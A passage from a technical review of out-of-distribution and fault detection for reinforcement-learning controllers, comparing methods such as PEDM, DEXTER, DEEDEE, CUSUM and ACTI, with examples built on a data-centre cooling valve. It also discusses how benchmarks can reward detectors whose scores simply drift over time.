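Evidence is mixed on whether detection improves with model size. Answer probabilities became more informative as models became more accurate. On CSQA, the AUROC of fDBD rose from 0.59 to 0.67 as Qwen 3 models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but was 0.66 at 32 billion. Larger models also make different mistakes, so a change in AUROC need not mean that the score itself has become better or worse.

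Another obstacle is that embedding distances, fDBD and mechanistic anomaly detection all require the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide. Plaut and colleagues could obtain answer probabilities for OpenAI's models but not the logits behind them. Semantic entropy requires only sampled answers and a way to compare their meanings, so an outside operator can apply it to a closed model, but must generate each answer several times.

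## Detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning

A learned cooling controller can face faulty observations, such as those from the recalibrated thermometer, and changes in the system's dynamics, such as new servers that give off more heat. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists faulty execution of actions, such as a cooling valve staying shut after a command to open.

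The action log records the command sent to the valve, not what the valve did, so a stuck valve changes the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, just as hotter servers do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) treats both as dynamics changes.

Any of these faults can also develop slowly. To imitate mechanical wear in a simulated lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues exaggerate each change in the lander's state by a factor that grows over 200 time steps. The first faulty steps are almost identical to normal ones, so a detector that examines one step at a time has little evidence of a fault.

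### Normal states, abnormal transition

Suppose the temperature in the data centre normally stays between 20 and 26 °C. The table compares two normal five-minute steps with one in which the valve is stuck shut.

| Case | Temperature before | Command | Temperature after |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Normal | 24.0 | Open valve | 23.0 |
| Normal | 24.0 | Close valve | 24.5 |
| Valve stuck shut | 24.0 | Open valve | 24.5 |

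In the faulty step, only the combination of an open command and a rising temperature is new. The command and both temperatures are familiar, and so is the rise from 24.0 to 24.5, which happens whenever the valve closes. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the temperature alone would therefore give the faulty step a normal score.

Delayed observations cause a similar problem. Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation of the lander with one from up to ten steps earlier. The lander had passed through all of those states, so a detector can find the fault only by comparing an observation with the actions or observations around it.

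### The agent's own uncertainty

Many agents estimate the sum of future rewards that would follow each action. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues proposed using the uncertainty of the Q-values as a detector score in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Nasvytis and colleagues credit this group with the first practical detection method for reinforcement learning.

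A score for detecting unfamiliar situations should measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent gains experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects, so even a familiar action can have unpredictable results.

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 12 by 4 squares, divided by a wall. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two halves, so the agent started on the right and had to go left. They compared two ways to estimate uncertainty:

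- **Bootstrapping.** The network had ten output layers, and each training example had a 20% chance of reaching any one of them. The score was the spread of their Q-values.
- **Dropout.** The network ran ten times on the same input with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The score was the spread over the ten runs.

With bootstrapping, uncertainty was higher in the swapped grid throughout training. It also fell in the original grid as the agent gained experience, as epistemic uncertainty should. Dropout showed neither pattern reliably, and at some points in training its uncertainty was higher in the familiar grid. This may be because basic dropout keeps producing varied outputs however much data the network has learned from, although a version that adjusts the dropout rate during training did no better. A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification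 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), classifies a situation as out-of-distribution when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro compared dropout with ensembles of separately trained agents and with DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of neurons. On the pole-balancing task, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.99, with a pole four times the normal length. DropConnect also reached 0.99, under very strong gravity, while dropout reached 0.78. Scores on the pendulum task were much lower, at 0.73 for dropout and DropConnect and 0.62 for the ensemble. These are each method's best scores on any altered version of the task, so typical performance was lower. The researchers preferred the ensemble mainly because its results varied least between training runs.

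Q-value uncertainty has a basic limitation for detecting dynamics changes, because it does not depend on what happens after the action. In the valve example, the agent has often opened the valve at 24 °C, so its estimates for that action should agree. They may diverge later if the fault pushes the room to unfamiliar temperatures.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) point out that Q-values depend on future states, so uncertainty about an unfamiliar state can spread back to the familiar states that lead to it. They count an alarm in one of those familiar states as a mistake because the current transition is normal, but it can sometimes give early warning, which an operator might welcome.

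### Predicting several steps ahead

Another approach is to predict future observations and compare the predictions with what happens. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, to generate plausible values for each sensor at the next step. To look further ahead, it feeds its predictions back in as if they were observations. The score is the average absolute difference between the observation at time $t$ and $N$ sampled predictions of it:

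$$s_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert o_t-\hat o_t^{(i)}\rVert_1.$$

Danesh and Fern used five networks with eight samples from each, so $N$ was 40. They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with 10,000 normal trajectories per task for training. At a random time in each test run, they introduced one of eight faults. Four were sensor faults, such as a wrong calibration or a reading stuck at zero. The others changed the dynamics through wind, gravity or the agent's body. The researchers chose faults that did not make the agent crash immediately, because a crash is easy to detect and leaves no time to react.

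Predicting further ahead helped detect slow sensor drift. Suppose a thermometer drifts by 0.01 °C per step. A prediction for the next step starts from a reading that has already drifted, so the error is only about 0.01 °C. Over 20 steps, the error grows to about 0.2 °C. But when a sensor suddenly went dead, longer predictions made detection worse, partly because they spread the evidence over more time steps. They also delayed alarms by about the number of steps predicted.

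Dynamics changes were harder to detect than observation faults. For one-step predictions on the seven tasks, the AUROC averaged over four kinds of prediction model was between 0.92 and 0.96 for observation faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for dynamics changes. Memory improved detection on a task with a jointed pendulum, where average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when the researchers replaced the memory with a short history of observations.

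The network receives past observations but not the agent's actions. It can partly infer the actions because the policy is fixed and responds to those observations. The inference is less reliable if the same observations can lead to different commands, for example when an operator intervenes.

On average, alarms came within about five to seven steps of a fault, but 9% to 18% of normal time steps also triggered one. For a cooling controller that acts every five minutes, even a 10% rate would mean about 29 false alarms a day. Danesh and Fern concluded that the false-alarm rate would have to be many times lower for practical use.

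### Predicting the next step from the action

Haider and colleagues used the action directly in a method called PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It contains five networks, each trained on a different random resample of normal transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every variable in the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and computes how far each one is from the state that actually follows. The score is the smallest error:

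$$s_{\mathrm{PEDM}}=\min_{b,k}\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i}-s_{t+1,i}\big)^2,$$

where $b$ is the network, $k$ the sample and $d$ the number of variables in the state.

In the valve example there is only one variable. Suppose two networks each draw three predictions for the temperature after the valve opens from 24 °C:

| | Sampled predictions | Smallest error if 23.2 follows | Smallest error if 24.5 follows |
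|---|---|---:|---:|
| Network 1 | 22.8, 23.1, 23.3 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| Network 2 | 22.9, 23.0, 23.4 | 0.04 | 1.21 |
| PEDM score | | 0.01 | 1.21 |

The stuck valve raises the score from 0.01 to 1.21 at the first faulty step, although both temperatures are familiar. PEDM uses the minimum because a single close prediction is enough to show that an outcome is plausible. With enough samples, some prediction would be close to almost any outcome, and the score would no longer detect unfamiliar ones. Haider and colleagues did not have this problem with 200 samples per network.

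Ensemble disagreement would not detect the stuck valve at this step, because the spread of the predictions is the same whether the temperature falls to 23.2 or rises to 24.5. In tests of severe dynamics changes on four simulated tasks, the variance of PEDM's predictions had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the error score.

Haider and colleagues also tried scoring each outcome by its likelihood under the predicted distributions. This worked about as well as the sampled errors for a cart-and-pole task with 5 state variables, but less well for a running robot with 23, where the AUROC was 0.84 instead of 0.93. They attribute this to the mismatch between density and probability that also affects image models. With many variables, even ordinary outcomes can have a low density.

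#### Faults that the controller compensates for

In the cart-and-pole experiments, the states stayed familiar while the transitions became abnormal. Severe faults, including changes of up to 100% in the strength of actions, reduced the agent's reward by only 2%, because the agent corrected for them and the pole stayed near its usual position. A nearest-neighbour detector that used only states did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. Adding actions and next states raised it to 0.65, and PEDM reached 0.96. Such a detector could reveal a failing valve while the controller still has enough spare cooling to compensate.

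PEDM performed near chance when Haider and colleagues changed the same quantities by only about 1%, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58. They consider this acceptable because the agent's reward hardly changed. They therefore judge a detector partly by whether a change matters to the agent, as well as by whether the transition is unfamiliar. They also acknowledge that a large change could leave the reward unaffected.

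PEDM had a clearer weakness in detecting slow sensor drift. On the tasks Danesh and Fern introduced, it detected random sensor noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC for drift was 0.57 on the cart-and-pole task and below 0.8 on five of the seven tasks. Each drifting reading is close to the one before, so one-step predictions from it remain fairly accurate.

### Faults that appear only over time

Nasvytis and colleagues designed tests in which the size of the noise stays the same but its pattern over time changes. They used autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on earlier ones:

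$$Y_t=\phi_1Y_{t-1}+\phi_2Y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t.$$

The term $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise drawn anew at each step. When both coefficients are zero, successive values are unrelated. When $\phi_1$ is 0.95, a high value is usually followed by another high value, as with the smudged camera lens. The third pattern uses $\phi_2$ instead, so each value depends on the one two steps earlier.

The simplest test shows why a one-step prediction error can miss such a change. The true state is constant and the observation is pure noise. Suppose the errors around the correct prediction are +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1 before the fault and +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 after it. Every squared error is 1 in both sequences, and PEDM scores each step separately, so it misses the change in order. Its AUROC in this test was 0.51.

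#### Time-series features and isolation forests

DEXTER, the method that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, examines the last ten observations together. For each state variable, it uses a software library to calculate hundreds of features, including the minimum, the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between readings a given number of steps apart. The designers included many kinds of features because they did not want to assume what a fault would look like.

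DEXTER then feeds the features of each variable to an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees trained on normal data. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits, so fewer splits mean a less familiar input. If the values are 20, 21, 22, 23 and 40, for example, a random split between 20 and 40 has an 85% chance of falling above 23, which would isolate 40 immediately. DEXTER averages the scores over all the state variables.

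In the test with a constant state, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 when the noise became correlated from one step to the next and 0.83 when it became correlated over two steps. It also outperformed PEDM in 17 of 18 tests that added noise to the observations of a moving agent. The tests used agents that had already trained with uncorrelated noise, so a detector could not succeed only by detecting the presence of noise.

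PEDM did well on one group of these tests. For a robot arm with noise correlated from one step to the next, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.87, but it fell to about 0.50 when the correlation skipped a step. This is probably because PEDM predicts each reading from only the previous one, so its errors can reflect a new relationship between consecutive readings but not one that spans two steps.

PEDM and DEXTER have complementary strengths. On severe faults in the cart-and-pole task, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER 0.55 to 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining them, since a sudden fault may be obvious in one step while a subtle one takes a longer window of steps to detect.

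#### The cumulative-sum rule

A detector can also accumulate weak evidence over time. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up how far the scores exceed their normal average. Nasvytis and colleagues used the rule

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the detector score and $\bar A$ is its average on normal data. Some versions also subtract a small allowance at each step so that minor fluctuations do not build up. The maximum with zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative balance that would delay a later alarm.

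Suppose the normal average is 0.50 and the alarm threshold for the running sum of deviations from it is 0.40. After a fault, the detector scores are 0.58, 0.62, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.59. The sum rises to 0.08, 0.20, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.45, so the alarm sounds at the fifth step. If normal scores often reach 0.65, none of these five scores would have justified an alarm by itself.

To choose the threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues recorded the highest sum in each held-out normal episode and aimed for a value that only 1% of episodes would exceed. In their published algorithm, though, the sum can fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment. A sum with a floor at zero is always at least as high as one without, so more than 1% of normal episodes could trigger a false alarm.

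With this rule, DEXTER detected correlated observation noise in 8 to 43 steps on average in the cart-and-pole and jointed-pendulum tasks. PEDM took 79 to 199 steps with the same rule, because accumulating scores cannot help much if they barely change. PEDM was much faster on severe faults in the cart-and-pole task, where it needed one to three steps and DEXTER needed at least 50.

A cumulative sum also accumulates harmless trends. When Mittag and colleagues used one as a standalone detector, its average AUROC over nine faults was 0.50, and its scores tended to rise late in fault-free episodes. The method needs a score whose average stays fairly constant during normal operation, which is hard to get from a controller that starts up, settles and shuts down.

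### Two features instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, found that two features could replace the 794 that DEXTER computes for each variable. DEEDEE keeps the isolation forests but uses only a mean and a measure of similarity. The paper's summary describes the mean as covering an episode, but the algorithm calculates both features from the last ten readings. For readings $x_1,\dots,x_w$, the similarity is

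$$k=c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right).$$

This is a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is largest when all the earlier readings equal the latest one and shrinks as they differ more from it. The constants $c$ and σ set its scale and sensitivity. With $c=1$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the readings 22, 23, 22, 23 have a mean of 22.5 and a similarity of $e^{-2/4}$, or 0.61.

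Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE uses about 600 times less computation than earlier detectors and is about 5% more accurate. The 600-fold figure roughly matches the difference in training time between DEEDEE, which took 2 seconds, and DEXTER, which took 20 minutes. PEDM took 4 minutes, so DEEDEE trained about 110 times faster than PEDM.

The second figure is for AUROC and depends on the test. With correlated observation noise, DEEDEE averaged 0.86 and DEXTER 0.81. The gap was about twice as large when the noise affected the underlying state. On the faults that Haider and colleagues introduced, however, DEEDEE averaged 0.76 and DEXTER 0.79. PEDM was far better than both on four of the five severe faults in the robot-arm task, where it scored at least 0.95 and DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

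#### Why two features can detect correlated noise

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise even though neither feature measures correlation. Reordering the first nine readings in a window changes neither the mean nor the similarity. The way the tests produce noise partly explains the detection. The table assumes pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, first uncorrelated and then with $\phi_1=0.95$.

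| Quantity in a ten-reading window | Uncorrelated | Correlated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation of the mean | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Average sum of squared differences from the last reading | 18 | 4 |

Uncorrelated readings largely cancel out, so their mean stays near zero. Correlated readings tend to fall on the same side of zero, which moves their mean away from zero, and to lie closer together, which raises their similarity. A detector can pick up either effect without using the order of the readings.

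#### What this says about the benchmarks

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of fault affect trajectories in similar ways that simple statistics can capture. Their results also suggest that the benchmarks are less varied than they seem. On correlated observation noise, a test designed to require sensitivity to patterns over time, a moving average of ten readings achieved an average AUROC of 0.78, close to DEXTER's 0.81.

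Another result raises doubts about the tests of dynamics changes. DEEDEE did no better on any severe fault than on the corresponding 1% change, and in the cart-and-pole task DEXTER did worse on all five severe faults than on the minor ones. A detector that responds to faults should detect severe ones more easily. These tests compare time steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same episode, so a score that rises during every episode would get a good AUROC even without a fault.

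The benchmarks also contain few faults that change how variables relate to each other. DEXTER and DEEDEE examine each state variable separately and do not use actions, so they could miss the stuck valve until the temperature moved outside its usual pattern. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across variables. Until such tests are common, DEEDEE is most useful as a low-compute baseline. If a more elaborate detector cannot beat it, the extra features are probably not worth adding.

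### Defining unfamiliarity by transition probability

Some researchers define an unfamiliar situation in reinforcement learning as a state that the agent rarely visited in training, and others define it as a change in the environment. Prashant and colleagues try to cover both by asking whether a transition's probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. The stuck valve fits this definition because a rise in temperature after an open command was very unlikely in training. A rarely visited state fits because the agent has too little experience to know what normally follows.

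The formal condition used by Prashant and colleagues, which compares the next state with the average next state in training, is less clear-cut. If an action leads to 22 °C or 24 °C with equal probability, the average is 23 °C, and both normal outcomes differ from it. Prashant and colleagues deliberately include highly random transitions because an agent cannot be sure what its action will do there. But this confuses unpredictability with unfamiliarity, and such transitions would still be flagged after more experience.

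The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each network compresses the next state into a short code and reconstructs it, with the current state as additional input. Transitions that were common in training should have small reconstruction errors. The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors exceed a threshold.

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks with altered physics or randomly disturbed actions. Its average AUROC for these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. It did better than PEDM on every task, but by only 0.015 on a walking robot. For unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94.

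#### What conformal prediction guarantees

To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method based on how a new score ranks among scores from held-out data. Suppose an operator has 99 scores from normal operation and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next normal score comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore 5%. In general, for $n$ calibration scores and a chosen rate α,

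$$P(s_{\text{new}}>\tau\mid\text{normal})\le\alpha,\qquad \tau=s_{(\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil)},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest calibration score.

This limits false alarms without requiring the model to be accurate or the scores to follow a bell curve. It does not indicate how many faults the detector will catch. If faulty transitions have the same scores as normal ones, the detector will catch only about 5% of them.

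Prashant and colleagues claim a different guarantee, that the detector catches at least a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions. Their calibration data contain only errors from the training environment, so the claim also requires assuming that unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as familiar ones. Even with that assumption, the algorithm as published sets the threshold so low at δ = 0.05 that 95% of familiar errors exceed it. A single autoencoder would then catch at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions, but only by flagging nearly everything.

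Requiring all five autoencoders to agree reduces false alarms, but still flags between 75% and 95% of familiar transitions, depending on how often the networks make large errors on the same ones. It also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate causes many false alarms. These false alarms do not affect their AUROC results.

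The standard guarantee also assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Consecutive transitions violate this assumption because each one depends on what came before. A thousand readings from one hot afternoon contain much less independent information than a thousand from different days.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories, and claims a guarantee only for recognising familiar transitions. One way to calibrate on trajectories is to take the highest score from each of 99 normal runs and use the 95th smallest of these as the alarm threshold. The chance of any alarm during a new normal run is then at most 5%, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The 5% limit is an average over normal runs, so a rare but normal situation, such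 as a restart after a power cut, may still trigger an alarm almost every time. Changing the policy or replacing equipment can break exchangeability, and the operator would then have to calibrate again.

### What came from image work, statistics and control

Control researchers took several scores from image work with little change. Mittag and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' image detector for their Mahalanobis score, although the distance dates from 1936. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's ensembles follow a method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested mainly on images. Autoencoders had also been used to find anomalies in images and other data before Prashant and colleagues applied them to transitions. A powerful autoencoder may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and this known weakness carries over.

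Change detection came from statistics, where engineers needed to notice shifts in a process from a series of measurements. Learned dynamics models came from control and from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the results of its actions to plan. PEDM combines a learned dynamics model with an ensemble design from image work by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. A 2018 planning method had already used similar ensembles to predict the next state.

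The choice of input can matter as much as the origin of the score. A Mahalanobis distance computed from temperature alone misses the stuck valve. The same formula can flag the rise if it uses the starting temperature, the command and the next temperature together, because the covariance matrix then reflects that temperatures normally fall after an open command. This works best when the relationship is close to linear. A learned dynamics model can represent more complicated responses, but it needs enough normal data to predict them accurately.

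## Testing a detector on control tasks

Photographs in an image benchmark have no meaningful order, so a researcher can score each one separately and compare the familiar with the unfamiliar. In a control run, the steps are ordered, and many detector scores drift from start to finish even when nothing is wrong. For example, a simulated lunar lander first falls through empty space, then nears the ground, where its legs touch down and its next state is harder to predict. A detector that uses prediction error will therefore tend to score the later steps higher in every run.

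The usual tests, including those by Nasvytis and colleagues and Aljaafari and colleagues, compare steps after a fault begins with earlier steps in the same run, so a detector can appear to work just because its score drifts upward over time. A counter that adds one at every step would have a perfect AUROC within each run, even if the fault began at a random step.

### A clock that beats a detector

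*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a counter of this kind with monitors meant to warn when a robot is failing. The counter uses no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most successful runs do. On a simulated task called PushT, it caught every failure and falsely flagged 6% of successes. FIPER, a published monitor, caught 98% of failures but falsely flagged 56% of successes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.971 for the counter and 0.712 for FIPER.

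The clock did well because a run stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, while every failed run continued to the 38-step limit. To confirm this, the researchers recorded 816 new runs with a different robot policy and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. Its alarms come late, and under a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, it never significantly outperformed FIPER.

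*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the same problem in its own robot experiments. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Both papers recommend comparing only runs that are still going at the same step. A quarter of the way through PushT, FIPER's balanced accuracy on such runs was 0.533, compared with exactly 0.5 for the clock, which assigns every run the same label.

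Some benchmarks of sensor recordings have a similar bias. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that anomalies in datasets from Yahoo and NASA cluster near the end, probably because many machines run until they fail and leave no later data. An algorithm that always picks the last point therefore has an excellent chance of being right. *PaAno* (2026) still lists anomalies placed only at the end among the flaws of commonly used benchmarks.

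### Matched-time comparison

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench, released in July 2026, to remove the effect of time. Each faulty run has a fault-free twin that starts from the same random seed. After the fault begins, the benchmark compares a detector's scores on the faulty run with its scores at the same steps of the twin.

The table shows invented scores for a six-step run with a fault starting at step 4. The detector misses one fault completely and responds to another.

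| Step | Fault-free twin | Fault it misses | Fault it responds to |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, late steps against early steps | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, matched-time | | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Comparing late steps with early ones gives a perfect result for both faults, even though one of them has no effect on the scores. The matched-time comparison gives 0.50 for that fault, which the detector misses.

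For the other fault, every score is 0.15 higher than the twin's score at the same step, but the AUROC is 0.89 instead of 1. The AUROC compares each faulty score with every clean score from steps 4 to 6, and the clean score at step 6 is higher than the faulty score at step 4. Drift can therefore still lower a useful detector's AUROC, although it can no longer make a useless detector look good.

#### Finding faults in clean runs

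Mittag and colleagues also measured the drift directly. They took fault-free runs, labelled the later steps as faulty, and computed the AUROC, which would be about 0.5 for a score without drift. Five of the eight detectors, including PEDM, which scores errors in predicting the next state, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which estimates how quickly similar trajectories move apart, got an AUROC of 0.81 on these clean runs. On real faults, its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared late steps with early ones, but 0.539 in the matched-time comparison. PEDM's AUROC fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. Drift can also lower a detector's AUROC. Kernel density estimation, which gives high scores to states that were rare in the training data, got 0.38 on clean runs because its scores tended to fall as the lander descended.

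#### Where a twin is unavailable

The operator of a real data centre cannot repeat a run without the fault, as a simulator can, but could compare the detector's new scores with those from normal runs at the same stage of operation. This comparison is less precise because weather and server load will differ.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the related problem of monitoring an agent's rewards for signs of decline. Rewards within a run depend on one another and follow different distributions at different times, which breaks the assumptions of standard tests for change. They derived a test that allows for this and was often orders of magnitude more powerful than standard tests. It can detect worse performance, but not a developing fault that the agent compensates for well.

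### Results from OOD-RL-Bench

For the first experiments with OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues trained one policy to land the spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free runs. They then tested the detectors on nine faults, using 20 runs of up to 500 steps for each. The fault always started at step 166. The table shows the best detector for each fault. FPR95 is the share of clean steps wrongly flagged.

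| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random sensor noise | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings drop to zero | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Delayed observations | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
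| Engine stuck on one action | Live run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Exaggerated movements | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Gradually exaggerated movements | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Exaggerated movements after one action only | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

The best detectors identify four of the faults almost perfectly, but for delayed observations and action-conditioned dynamics (the last row), they would flag most clean steps in order to catch 95% of faulty ones. These results slightly overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the best detector for each fault was chosen after the test, while an operator has to choose one before knowing what will go wrong.

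#### Recorded and live faults

The researchers applied five faults by editing recordings of normal flights, which is quick and gives every detector identical data. Editing a recording would not work for a stuck engine, because the recorded flight path is not one the changed action could have produced. They therefore introduced the other four faults while the lander was flying, so the policy could react.

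Edited recordings also leave out the controller's reaction to false readings, such as the overcooling that follows the thermometer's recalibration. The near-perfect results for sensor noise come from flights in which the policy never received the noisy readings. The omission may make the test too hard for delayed observations, because a lander that acted on old observations would probably fly badly and give a detector more evidence.

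Kernel density estimation did best on the stuck engine even though it ignores actions, because the fault soon pushed the lander into unfamiliar states. It detected the fault only through those states, so it would probably do worse with a controller that compensated well.

#### Averages and severity

No detector did best on every fault. The table gives averages over all nine, with the detection delay in steps.

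| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

These averages depend on how severe the researchers made each fault. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when they multiplied every change in the lander's state by 2.2, but only 0.608 when they multiplied it by 1.15. A milder set of faults would have lowered the scores and might have changed the ranking.

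### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the next alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues reported it alongside AUROC because AUROC does not provide a rule for raising an alarm. When a detector never raises an alarm, researchers usually count the delay up to the end of the run, which is 334 steps in OOD-RL-Bench.

PEDM had the best average AUROC and the longest average delay. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of fault-free transitions, and most faulty scores fell below it even though they were above those of the clean twin. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of clean scores, which is easier to exceed. The delays therefore depend on the threshold as well as the quality of the scores. For movements exaggerated by a factor of 2.2, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.90 against 0.93) but raised its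 alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

A detector can also achieve a short delay by raising frequent false alarms. One that flagged 5% of steps at random would have an average delay of about 20 steps for any fault, so a delay means little unless the paper also reports how often the same threshold flags clean steps.

### Choosing the faults before running the detectors

In November 2026 the same three researchers published a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. It introduces a detector called ACTI and compares it with 14 others on six simulated tasks: the lunar lander, a jointed pendulum, three moving robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

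The researchers trained ten policies for each task and treated each policy as one observation when they calculated uncertainty. A policy's behavior is similar across its runs, and the detectors fitted to it share training data, so a thousand runs from one policy are weak evidence of how a detector would work with another. The earlier OOD-RL-Bench results came from a single policy.

Researchers can also bias a comparison by choosing severities after learning which ones suit their detector. Nasvytis and colleagues chose noise levels that cut an agent's reward by roughly 1%, 25% and 50%. Before running any detector, the ACTI researchers measured how much each fault changed the data from a pilot policy, then fixed five levels from about 20% to 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce. They excluded a fault from a task if, for example, a stronger setting had a clearly smaller effect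 or made the simulator unstable.

Thirty-nine of the 54 combinations of fault and task qualified. Only four faults qualified in all six tasks: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in readings, and a stuck action. The researchers had planned to require six such faults, but lowered the number after this screening and before testing any detector.

The main results use only these four faults, and detectors had nearly solved the first three in OOD-RL-Bench. Delayed observations and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench, each failed to qualify in four of the six tasks. The screening made the comparison between detectors fairer, but it also made the test easier, so the higher scores in the ACTI study are not a sign of progress since July.

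### What made ACTI work

A large error in predicting the next state can mean that something is wrong, or only that the step is hard to predict. ACTI's designers hoped to separate the two with a second model that works backwards. The forward model $q_f$ gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action. The reverse model $q_r$ gives the probability of the earlier state from the later one and the same action. If a step is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out of the difference:

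$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),\qquad z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at step $t$ in fault-free runs, so the score allows for normal drift. If the difference at step 300 is normally 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, values of 1.1 and −0.1 both give $z=3$. ACTI's final score is the average of $z$ over the last 20 steps. On Breakout, measuring the distance from normal gave an AUROC of 0.92, while the raw difference gave 0.49, no better than guessing.

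ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, 0.905 for DEXTER and 0.827 for the Mahalanobis distance. Its advantage was largest for the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. It scored each transition about 127 times faster than PEDM.

#### The reverse model did not help

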